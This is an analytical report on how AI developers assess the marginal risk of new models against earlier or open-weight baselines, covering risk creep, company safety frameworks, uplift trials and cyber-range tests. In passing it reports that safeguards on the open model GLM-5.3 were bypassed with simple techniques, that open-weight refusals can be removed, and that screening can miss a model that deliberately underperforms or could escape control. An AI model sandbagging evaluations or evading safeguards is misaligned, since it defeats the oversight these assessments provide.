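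## When earlier AI models become the baseline

A developer can assess a new model without human participants by testing it against models that are already available. If the new model does no better on tests of dangerous skills, releasing it should add little risk. This comparison costs far less than a laboratory trial, but its baseline rises whenever someone releases a better model.

### The gpt-oss comparison

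Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers estimated how dangerous the model could become if misused (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Because users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, the researchers tested both the ordinary model and a worst-case version that they had made as capable as they could in biology or hacking. The worst-case version represented what an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing could achieve.

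In biology, OpenAI compared the worst-case version of its open-weight model with three existing open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to estimate how much the release would add to the capabilities anyone could already download. OpenAI also compared it with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, so a model that scored lower than o3 was presumably below that level too. That conclusion is about absolute capability and would hold even if no other open-weight model existed.

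| Biology test | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on creating a biological threat | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three |

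(The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss, so its scores differ slightly from those OpenAI published for the released model.)

SecureBio ran four more biology tests. On average, the worst-case version scored about as well as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, so these tests left out two of the three open-weight rivals, and their baseline was out of date by the time the study was published.

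In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. The worst-case version of gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on every test, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. These results suggest that gpt-oss was not very dangerous by the standards of the time. They don't measure what gpt-oss added beyond other downloadable models, because the comparison included none.

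Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of models people could already download, but did not substantially advance them. These results, along with OpenAI's analysis of threats and available safeguards, contributed to its decision to release the model.

The comparison probably overstates the gap between gpt-oss and its open-weight rivals, since OpenAI lacked the capacity to also make worst-case versions of the rivals. But a determined attacker with better data and tools might get more capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run and adapt, or how often it makes things up. An attacker might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model that is less trouble to use.

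Wallace and colleagues advise developers of open-weight models to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, even when the marginal risk is small, because a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without a clear jump at any one release. gpt-oss is now one of the models that the next developer can use as a baseline.

### Fifteen small steps

Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make every new model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this build-up "risk creep". Suppose that without AI there is a 1% chance each year of a certain kind of attack, and that fifteen models then come out, each of which raises the risk by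 5% of its current level. The risk after the fifteenth is

1% × 1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08%.

| Releases so far | Yearly risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.28% | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 1.63% | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 2.08% | 5% | 108% |

If fifteen successive models each raise the risk by 5% over the previous model, each developer can truthfully report a 5% increase, even though the risk has more than doubled overall. Six companies each releasing three models a year would release fifteen models in ten months.

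With real releases, the total could grow more slowly than in the example, or even fall. A model that trails the best one available may add almost nothing, and defenders may improve their protections between releases. The 5% figures alone are not enough to work out how the total is changing.

A trial could not realistically detect one of these steps either. If 5% of novices succeed at a task with the old model and 5.25% with the new one, a trial would need about 200,000 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. After fifteen such steps, the success rate would be about 10.4%, and a trial against the original baseline would need only about 630 people per group. Developers who test each model only against the one before it could therefore find no significant difference fifteen times in a row, even with large and careful trials.

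### What six companies allow themselves

The choice of baseline matters most when a developer uses it to decide how well to protect a model. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, looked at the published safety frameworks of 13 organizations. At least six companies explicitly or implicitly allowed comparisons with competitors' models.

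| Company | Date of text | What the company compares its model with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | The best models of 2023 for one weapons threshold, and rivals' models when it justifies going ahead |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival's model of "High" or "Critical" capability with weaker safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A world without this particular model |
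| Microsoft | February 2025 | Existing tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

The last four rows give the wording in force in October 2025, which those companies may have changed since.

Anthropic has changed its approach the most. The first version of its policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under an exception in place by 2025, Anthropic might lower its protections if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then press the US government to regulate.

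Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains that exception, because Anthropic has dropped most of the commitment to which the exception applied. The company used to promise to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates the measures it plans to take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and does not commit to taking the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version as current in December.

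The new policy does require more disclosure. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's absolute risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must report how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the report.

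Competitors can also make Anthropic stricter. If all the other developers of highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protections and to delay its work until it does. These commitments depend heavily on Anthropic's judgment, since it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether the conditions apply.

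OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a model of "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the competitor has done so and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change, share information to support it and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that this policy drew criticism when it appeared.

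The promise to stay ahead of the competitor offers limited protection. If OpenAI blocked 99% of harmful requests and a competitor blocked 40%, OpenAI could fall to 41% and still keep that promise. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent such a drop, and OpenAI itself decides whether that condition holds.

OpenAI may soon change this clause. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability.

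Anthropic and OpenAI both use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons refers to the models of 2023, and OpenAI's biological threshold refers to the tools of 2021. Both companies then allow a comparison with current competitors to affect how they respond. A company could therefore report that a model has passed a serious threshold and still argue that strong protections would achieve little.

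Meta's 2025 definition is stricter about cause and effect than the others. A model reaches its "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Suppose two developers have each released a model that is good enough for an attack. Removing either one would not prevent the attack, so neither meets the definition. The first model should have met it at release, before the second existed, so Meta's rule depends on its developer having noticed at the time. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

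Microsoft's text is the clearest example of a post-AI baseline because it names open-weight models. Amazon's text refers to "existing tools", which could include other AI models, but its 2026 planning trial used a pre-AI baseline, comparing people who had Amazon's model with people who had only the web.

Developers of general-purpose AI can follow a European Union code of practice to comply with the EU's AI Act. GovAI reads the code as allowing them to take open-weight models into account when they set security measures, such as preventing theft of a model's weights. GovAI finds it less clear whether they may do the same for safety measures, such as stopping the model from helping with harm.

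There is good reason to treat the security of model weights differently from safeguards on a chatbot. A thief gains little from stealing weights that are no better than free ones, so guarding such weights closely prevents little harm. But safeguards on a popular chatbot also affect people who would never download and run a model themselves.

### The case for comparing with competitors

The companies' reasoning is more persuasive when one sets it out in steps:

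1. Another available model is at least as good at helping with a certain kind of harm.
2. That model has weaker safeguards.
3. Attackers blocked by a developer's safeguards would use the other model instead, with about the same success.
4. The developer's extra safeguards therefore prevent few attacks.
5. Those safeguards have costs, such as refusing legitimate users, slowing releases or losing customers to a competitor.
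6. The developer can therefore weaken them with little loss of safety.

Anthropic adds a reason that concerns competition more than attackers. If careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

Checking the first two steps is difficult. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold. Judging another developer's closed model is even harder, because developers publish test results that are hard to compare and may keep some of their safeguards secret. Companies also have a commercial motive to believe that a competitor's model is more dangerous or less protected than it really is.

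These steps are much easier to check for open-weight models. Anyone can download and test one, and a developer can assume that determined users will remove its refusals. Mistakes are also more likely to be cautious ones. OpenAI did less to draw out the capabilities of rival models than those of gpt-oss, which made its own model look more dangerous by comparison. The argument is therefore strongest when the other model is open-weight and weakest when a company relies on guesses about a competitor's closed service.

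### Would attackers really switch?

The third step depends on what attackers know and do. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions for it to hold:

- **Awareness.** Attackers know that the less protected model exists and can help them.
- **Low switching costs.** They can start using it without much trouble.
- **No complementarities.** They gain nothing from using both models together.

GovAI considers the first two questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may use the best-known chatbot because it is familiar, even if another model would be more useful. Switching to an open-weight model can require powerful hardware and some technical skill, although hosting services make this easier.

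Even a fairly small failure of these conditions can matter. Suppose a developer's safeguards block 1,000 would-be attackers. If 90% of them know of an equally good, unprotected model, and 80% of those manage to switch, then 720 get help elsewhere and 280 do not. Removing the safeguards would increase the number of attackers with AI help by 39%, from 720 to 1,000. To claim that the safeguards achieve almost nothing, the developer would need evidence that both percentages are close to 100.

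Attackers who can switch models may also benefit if the developer removes its safeguards. Two models with the same average score can have different strengths, so an attacker can use each for the part of a task it does best. For example, gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on one biology test and clearly ahead on another. A developer would have to compare the models at every important step of an attack, and then test them together, before concluding that its own model added nothing.

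Little evidence exists on how attackers choose models. Researchers could gather some by asking people in a trial to complete a task after one model has refused to help. If most quickly find another model that works, the third step is sound for people like them. If many give up, the safeguards are more effective than the companies assume in their argument.

### Harms that grow with the number of users

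The argument about switching applies only when someone is trying to cause harm. It doesn't apply when a chatbot gives bad medical advice or encourages a delusion, because the person affected is using whichever model they have rather than looking for the least protected one.

Suppose a small company's chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them each year, or 10 people. A larger company's chatbot has 500 million users and, because of better safeguards, harms one in 10 million, or 50 people. If the larger company lowers its safeguards to the small company's level, its chatbot will harm 500 people a year and the total will rise from 60 to 510, even though its rate of harm will be no higher than the small company's.

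This objection counts against applying the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause to ordinary consumer safety. It doesn't count directly against the clause itself, which applies only to the categories of extreme risk that OpenAI's framework tracks. At the time of the gpt-oss study, these were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

Loss of control is closer to the consumer cases than to deliberate misuse. If one poorly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second with the same independent chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might work together or make each other's behavior worse, so the risk could be higher than the sum of the individual risks. A competitor's carelessness would then be a reason for a developer to use more protection.

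### A wider attack on marginal risk

The AI researcher David Krueger rejects marginal risk as a standard for catastrophic dangers. He imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. The existence of another equally careless laboratory would not make the first one's conduct acceptable.

Regulators of biological research sometimes reason in a similar way. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk. But regulators strictly supervise those laboratories, as Williams and colleagues point out, while AI developers mostly make the comparison themselves.

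Krueger also has practical objections. He counts between three and ten leading AI developers, so one developer's share of the total risk would be between a tenth and a third. If the total were a 10% chance of human extinction, a tenth of it would still be 1%, far more than most people would accept from a company. Developers can also get around a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps. Seven releases that each raise the risk by 5% would together raise it by 41%, even if a single release with that effect would have been forbidden. Krueger suggests that one could limit how fast each developer raises the risk, but ten developers who each added 1% a month would together still raise it by about 10% a month.

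One person who replied to Krueger disputed the simple division into shares. In that person's example, the first AI system powerful enough to kill everyone determines what happens to the world. Each developer has an 80% chance of building such a system and a 10% chance of having made it safe.

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0 points |
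| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds far less than a third of the total. Krueger accepted the correction but replied that simple division works better for small risks. That is true if the risks are independent. Three developers who each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe create a total risk of 2.97%, and each adds about one percentage point. Krueger noted that real risks are probably not independent, because the developers use similar technology.

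The correction strengthens his main objection. Any of the three developers in the table could truthfully report that leaving the race would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 2.9 percentage points. The three figures add up to less than 9 points, although the total risk is 89%. No developer's assessment would include the remaining 80 or so points, which the developers could remove only by stopping together. With a risk that high, even a selfish developer should want everyone to stop, provided it could trust the others to do so.

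Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a miner who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that the miner would have become ill even without the exposure at its mine. Some legal systems would hold all of them liable anyway, because otherwise none would be responsible. An AI developer that lowered its safeguards because a competitor's were weak might be held liable too, especially if it had earlier acknowledged the danger.

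Another reply was that Krueger had misunderstood why people work at safety-minded AI companies. According to this reply, they think their work improves the chances of a good outcome, and they don't justify it by saying that it adds little risk. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the use of marginal risk as an accepted policy standard, not individuals' reasons. This distinction is useful for judging Anthropic's policy, which relies on both kinds of reasoning. Showing that marginal risk is small doesn't show that safety research benefits, so that claim needs its own evidence.

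Krueger's objections are a convincing case against using marginal risk alone to decide how much danger is acceptable. But estimating marginal risk is still useful, because a developer with a fixed budget needs to know whether another filter would stop any attackers or just send them to a different model.

### Reporting both baselines

Different decisions require different baselines. A developer considering one release needs the post-AI figure, an estimate of what that release will change. A government deciding how much to spend on defenses, or whether the industry has gone too far, needs the pre-AI figure.

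Researchers could compare a new model with both the internet alone and the best open-weight model already available by running one trial with three groups. This needs 50% more people than a two-group trial with groups of the same size, and the internet-only group gets harder to maintain as AI spreads into ordinary software. It would also be useful to add a fixed AI baseline, such as an open-weight model from 2023, which researchers can keep and use unchanged for years. They can't do this with the closed models of that year, which makes it harder to test a threshold like Anthropic's that refers to the best models of 2023.

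Reporting both numbers would make risk creep visible but not stop it. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen also recommend that developers disclose more about what affects the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers can't use a limit on each release to determine when that will happen.

Suppose regulators allowed each release to raise the risk by up to 10% over the previous one, but capped the total increase at 50% above the pre-AI baseline. If each release raised the risk by 5%, the total increase would be 48% after eight releases and 55% after the ninth. The ninth developer would have to hold back its model, even though it raised the risk by the same proportion as each of the eight its competitors had already released. It could fairly object that it was being restricted because of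 their decisions. If the earlier models were closed, regulators could instead require all nine developers to strengthen their safeguards. If they were open-weight, nobody could withdraw them, and any reduction in risk would have to come from other defenses, such as faster repair of software flaws or stricter checks on orders for dangerous biological materials.

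## Keeping assessments current as open models improve

A comparison with downloadable models goes out of date as those models improve. A developer may show in spring that its closed model helps attackers far more than anything they can download. By autumn a downloadable model may offer the same help, and nobody can withdraw it. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is called their *lag*, and it gives a rough idea of how long a comparison will stay accurate.

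### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the same index, then counting the days between that model's release and the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

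The lag also depends on the day it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days by then.

In cybersecurity the gap looks larger. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a short analysis for the research group Epoch AI from October 2026, Barry compares models on an index built from hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

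Part of the difference from Raschka's figure comes from timing. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so it was only four or five months behind at release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also measures the gap at release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched a closed model four months older on short hacking tasks and one nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

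The measured gap between open and frontier models also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Public questions can leak into training data, and developers can tune their models to them, so public tests probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

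An assessor should use the lag for the skill that matters to the threat, and plan for the short end of the range. The lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. The Decoder reports a study in which open models trailed by about 5.7 months on hacking tasks, while the length of task that AI could complete doubled every 5.7 months. At that rate, by the time an open model catches up with a closed one, the best closed models can handle tasks twice as long.

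### A trial that took eight months to reach readers

Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial shows how these lags compare with the time research takes. The table's dates for open models assume that they trailed the closed models of June 2025 by either two to six months, Raschka's figure for flagship releases, or eight to ten months, the lag measured on private benchmarks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late June 2025 | Novices begin work with the leading closed models |
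| Early August 2025 | OpenAI releases the open-weight model gpt-oss |
| Late August 2025 | The laboratory work ends |
| August to December 2025 | Open models catch up with the closed models of June, on the shorter lag |
| February 2026 | Hong and colleagues publish the results |
| February to April 2026 | Open models catch up, on the longer lag |

Four new frontier models came out while the trial's participants were still in the laboratory, according to METR. The open-weight model gpt-oss, released the same summer, scored close to OpenAI's o3 on some biology tests. Nobody repeated the trial with an open model, so test scores are the only evidence of when one caught up.

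By the time the results were public, downloadable models had probably matched the closed models in the trial or were about to. The trial was still useful, now as evidence of what a novice could do with a free model that no developer was monitoring, but developers could no longer use it to judge whether their newest closed models were safe to release.

### The 2024 verdict on software flaws

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk from software flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not shift the balance sharply towards attackers. Because they stated these assumptions, others can check them.

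AI models have become much better at hacking. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model solved 73% of them a year later. Within months, according to Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, the open model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 worth of computing. Kapoor and colleagues had relied partly on the fact that nobody was known to have automated such work maliciously with an open model. The Firefox attacks were produced by researchers, not criminals, but they show that an open model can now do this work.

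Defenders still get access to advanced cyber capabilities first, but only by a few months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 about as strong as Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, although Epoch AI's index places it five points lower. They also used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic has an interest in this finding because it sells competing closed models, but users can remove an open model's refusals anyway.

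It is less clear whether the balance has shifted. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

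A wave of serious software flaws and reported break-ins, which people called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. Lambert also noted that an attacker who finds a browser flaw still has to get people to visit a malicious page.

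A quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about what a leak in April would have done. By August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview to search for flaws for four months, a head start they would not have had with a leak in April. Attacks can also take much longer than a month to plan or discover.

The 2024 conclusion is therefore out of date on what open models can do. It is still uncertain whether these models have greatly increased the harm, and a new analysis would have to start from the attacks and defenses of late 2026.

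### What the network tests leave out

To test whole attacks, AISI uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The May results come from Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), and the December results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

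| Published | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 |
| Summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Stalled after about step 11 of The Last Ones |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved Zero Energy in every completed run |

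The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten could easily be luck. The December result is much stronger. Zero Energy has better security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

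These tests measure what a model can do on its own. None of them includes a group of people attacking the same network with ordinary tools, so they can't measure the marginal risk. AISI's 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is an estimate of how long an expert would take, not of how often criminals with stolen passwords, ready-made software or a hired specialist would succeed.

Against a weakly defended network, such criminals might do well without AI. The attack in The Last Ones also begins with the attacker already inside the network. Real attackers often get that access by phishing or buying a password. In summer 2026, models from four companies reached real systems by accident during security tests. Martin reports that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, which a person could also have done.

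Zero Energy is more likely to show a real difference, because the easy methods should fail there. At $100 an hour, an invented but plausible rate, $50 would buy half an hour of a human expert's time. To measure marginal risk, AISI could give human teams the same network, the same starting access and a range of budgets, and record how often they succeed.

Benchmark scores for open models also leave out the comparison with existing tools. Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from an open model's training data, which lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. If the developer's previous model scored 30%, the filtering has removed only a sixth of the improvement, and someone with the weights could train the model on the missing material. These scores would show how quickly open models were improving, but not how much the new model would help an attacker who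 already had other tools.

### Repeating large trials

Luca Righetti's essay for METR proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using benchmarks to test each new model in between. The trials would show whether high benchmark scores translate into real uplift. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a benchmark. METR gives about $0.4 million for a leading virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. AI companies could share the cost of trials, or government institutes could run them. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, because Active Site's trial needed four people's full attention for over a year.

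Two trials a year would still leave readers with old results. If each trial took eight months from its first session to publication, as Active Site's did, the newest published results would be for models that were current eight to 14 months earlier. If each took three months instead, the range would be three to nine months. Faster analysis would therefore help more than a third trial each year. Developers could also see the main result before the paper was ready.

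The benchmarks used between trials must also be able to rule out danger, and many no longer can. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61% on a virology test where experts score 21.6%.

Righetti also suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting participants and test each new model with them. This would avoid the long setup before each trial, but few participants would use each model. For example, if researchers recruited 20 novices a month, gave half of them AI, and switched to the newest model every two months, each model would have 20 users. Researchers could compare those users with 60 internet-only participants recruited over six months. Even then, if 5% of the internet-only group succeeded, a model would have to raise the success rate to about 47% for the trial to have a 95% chance of detecting its effect.

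Pooling several similar models would give more precise results but would hide a sudden improvement in the latest one. The internet-only group's results may also change over the months, for example if better tutorials appear online, so researchers should first compare people who took part at the same time. Continuous recruitment is more useful for measuring time saved or steps completed, which requires fewer people than measuring a pass-or-fail outcome.

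### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift without a new trial. Researchers would take models that have already been through trials and fit a regression, a formula that relates uplift to benchmark scores:

U = β₀ + β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + …

U is the uplift ratio, and each β after the first is how much U changes when its corresponding score rises by one point. The method needs few resources, and the proposal would reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit.

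Here is a small example with one benchmark and four invented models:

| Model | Benchmark score | Uplift ratio in a trial | Ratio from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.1 | 1.11 |
| B | 30 | 1.3 | 1.27 |
| C | 40 | 1.4 | 1.43 |
| D | 50 | 1.6 | 1.59 |

The average score is 35 and the average ratio is 1.35. To get the slope, one multiplies each model's distance from the average score by its distance from the average ratio, adds up the results (8), and divides by the sum of the squared score distances (500). That gives 0.016, and the line is

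U = 0.79 + 0.016 × score.

A fifth model with a score of 45 should have an uplift ratio of about 1.51, with a 95% prediction interval from 1.35 to 1.67. This estimate is reasonable because the new model's score falls between those of two models that researchers have tested.

If the new model scores 90 instead, the line predicts 2.23, with an interval of roughly 1.9 to 2.6, but that interval assumes the straight line continues far beyond the data. A curve in which uplift grows exponentially fits the four models about as well. Like the line, it predicts 1.51 at a score of 45, but it predicts 2.59 at 90. The true figure could be much higher than either prediction if the new model is the first that can find a novice's mistakes, since undetected mistakes might be what kept people from finishing the task.

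A limit on predicted uplift can also be impossible to reach. The maximum score on this benchmark is 100, so the line can never predict a ratio above 2.39. Vaccaro and colleagues use a ratio of 5 as an example of a worrying effect. If regulators ordered a new trial whenever the predicted ratio reached 5, the line would never trigger one.

Models sometimes improve faster than past trends predict. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. A formula fitted to earlier models would have missed some of that gain until someone tested the new model. Even with the new test scores, the formula could misestimate uplift, because the relationship between scores and uplift might have changed.

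The existing trials are also too noisy to support more than a rough formula. For planning how to acquire a biological weapon, Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.1 from the document Anthropic published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 1.5 for the same model in a later trial. That 0.6 difference is larger than the whole range in the invented example. With so few trials, adding more benchmarks would mostly make the formula fit the noise. For now, it is reasonable to use a prediction to decide which model to study first, but not to justify skipping a trial of a model that scores higher than any in the data.

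### Retesting when a capability appears

Assessors can also retest when a model reaches a set level of ability, whatever the date. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with tests that take few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. In its cybersecurity example, assessors first tell the model which pieces of code contain a planted flaw. A model that clearly fails with this help is unlikely to find flaws in real software, but success shows only that a harder test is needed, such as finding real flaws with less guidance.

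Screening models with simple tests first saves effort on weaker models, including many small open ones. Screening can miss a dangerous model if testers prompt it badly or if it deliberately underperforms. The most advanced models will pass most simple tests, so screening them saves little effort.

The limit must be reached early enough to leave time for a response. On Zero Energy, one OpenAI model never succeeded and the next two that AISI tested always did, so an assessor who waited for the first complete success would have had no warning. Assessors can get earlier warning by counting the steps a model completes. On the range The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 of 32 steps before Mythos Preview solved it.

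An eight-month human trial is longer than the four-to-seven-month lag AISI reports between closed and open models, so a trial that begins when a closed model becomes dangerous may finish after an open one has caught up. Righetti notes that recent filters for chemical and biological dangers probably also took months to engineer, and recommends building such safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

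Even an unchanged model should be reassessed if, for example, it becomes much cheaper to run or a serious incident shows that an assumption was wrong. After the December test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, by fromIT, an IT company that sells security services, reports the NCSC's view that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

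### Closed models as advance warning

The lag gives assessors some time to prepare, which AISI calls a preparation time for defenders. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability with its safeguards off, assessors can assume that a downloadable model may soon have it too. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, 2026, so if open models stay four to seven months behind, one could match its hacking ability between mid-March and mid-June 2027. It could happen sooner, because the older GPT-6 Astra solved the same network.

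AISI warns that the past lag between closed and open models doesn't show whether open models will match the latest jumps in closed models. Open models may also catch up on some skills before others, as GLM-5.2 did on short tasks. Assessors get more advance warning if developers share results from unreleased models, because Raschka's calculation counts only from a closed model's public release.

An open model can add risk even when it only matches an older closed model, because open models are often cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $0.28 at its developer's prices. An attacker could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek for the same money. Success rates alone would not show this difference.

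Righetti limits the proposal for twice-yearly trials to releases that a developer can reverse. For those releases, a few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. With open weights, a trial's findings would arrive after people had copied the model, too late for the developer to reverse the release.

The developer of an open model therefore needs evidence about the model's risks before publishing the weights. It can use trials of closed models with similar abilities, then compare its model with those models and test how much more capable an expert could make its model through further training. If no such trial exists, the developer can offer the model through its own service while researchers run one. A delay of several months disadvantages users who need a private or adaptable model. The case for delay is strong when the model would be the first downloadable one with a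 dangerous skill, but weak when equally capable weights are already public.

### Who keeps watch

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended against restricting open weights at that time. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, instead proposed an ongoing government program to reassess marginal risk. The government would continually collect evidence on the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the evidence passed them.

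In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind NTIA's report. Part of the work continues at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests advanced models. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on September 17, 2026, when the model was already widely available. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government considered a ban that summer and decided against it. Tests like CAISI's provide the evidence NTIA wanted, but unless officials agree beforehand what result would justify action, they will repeat the same debate with each new model.

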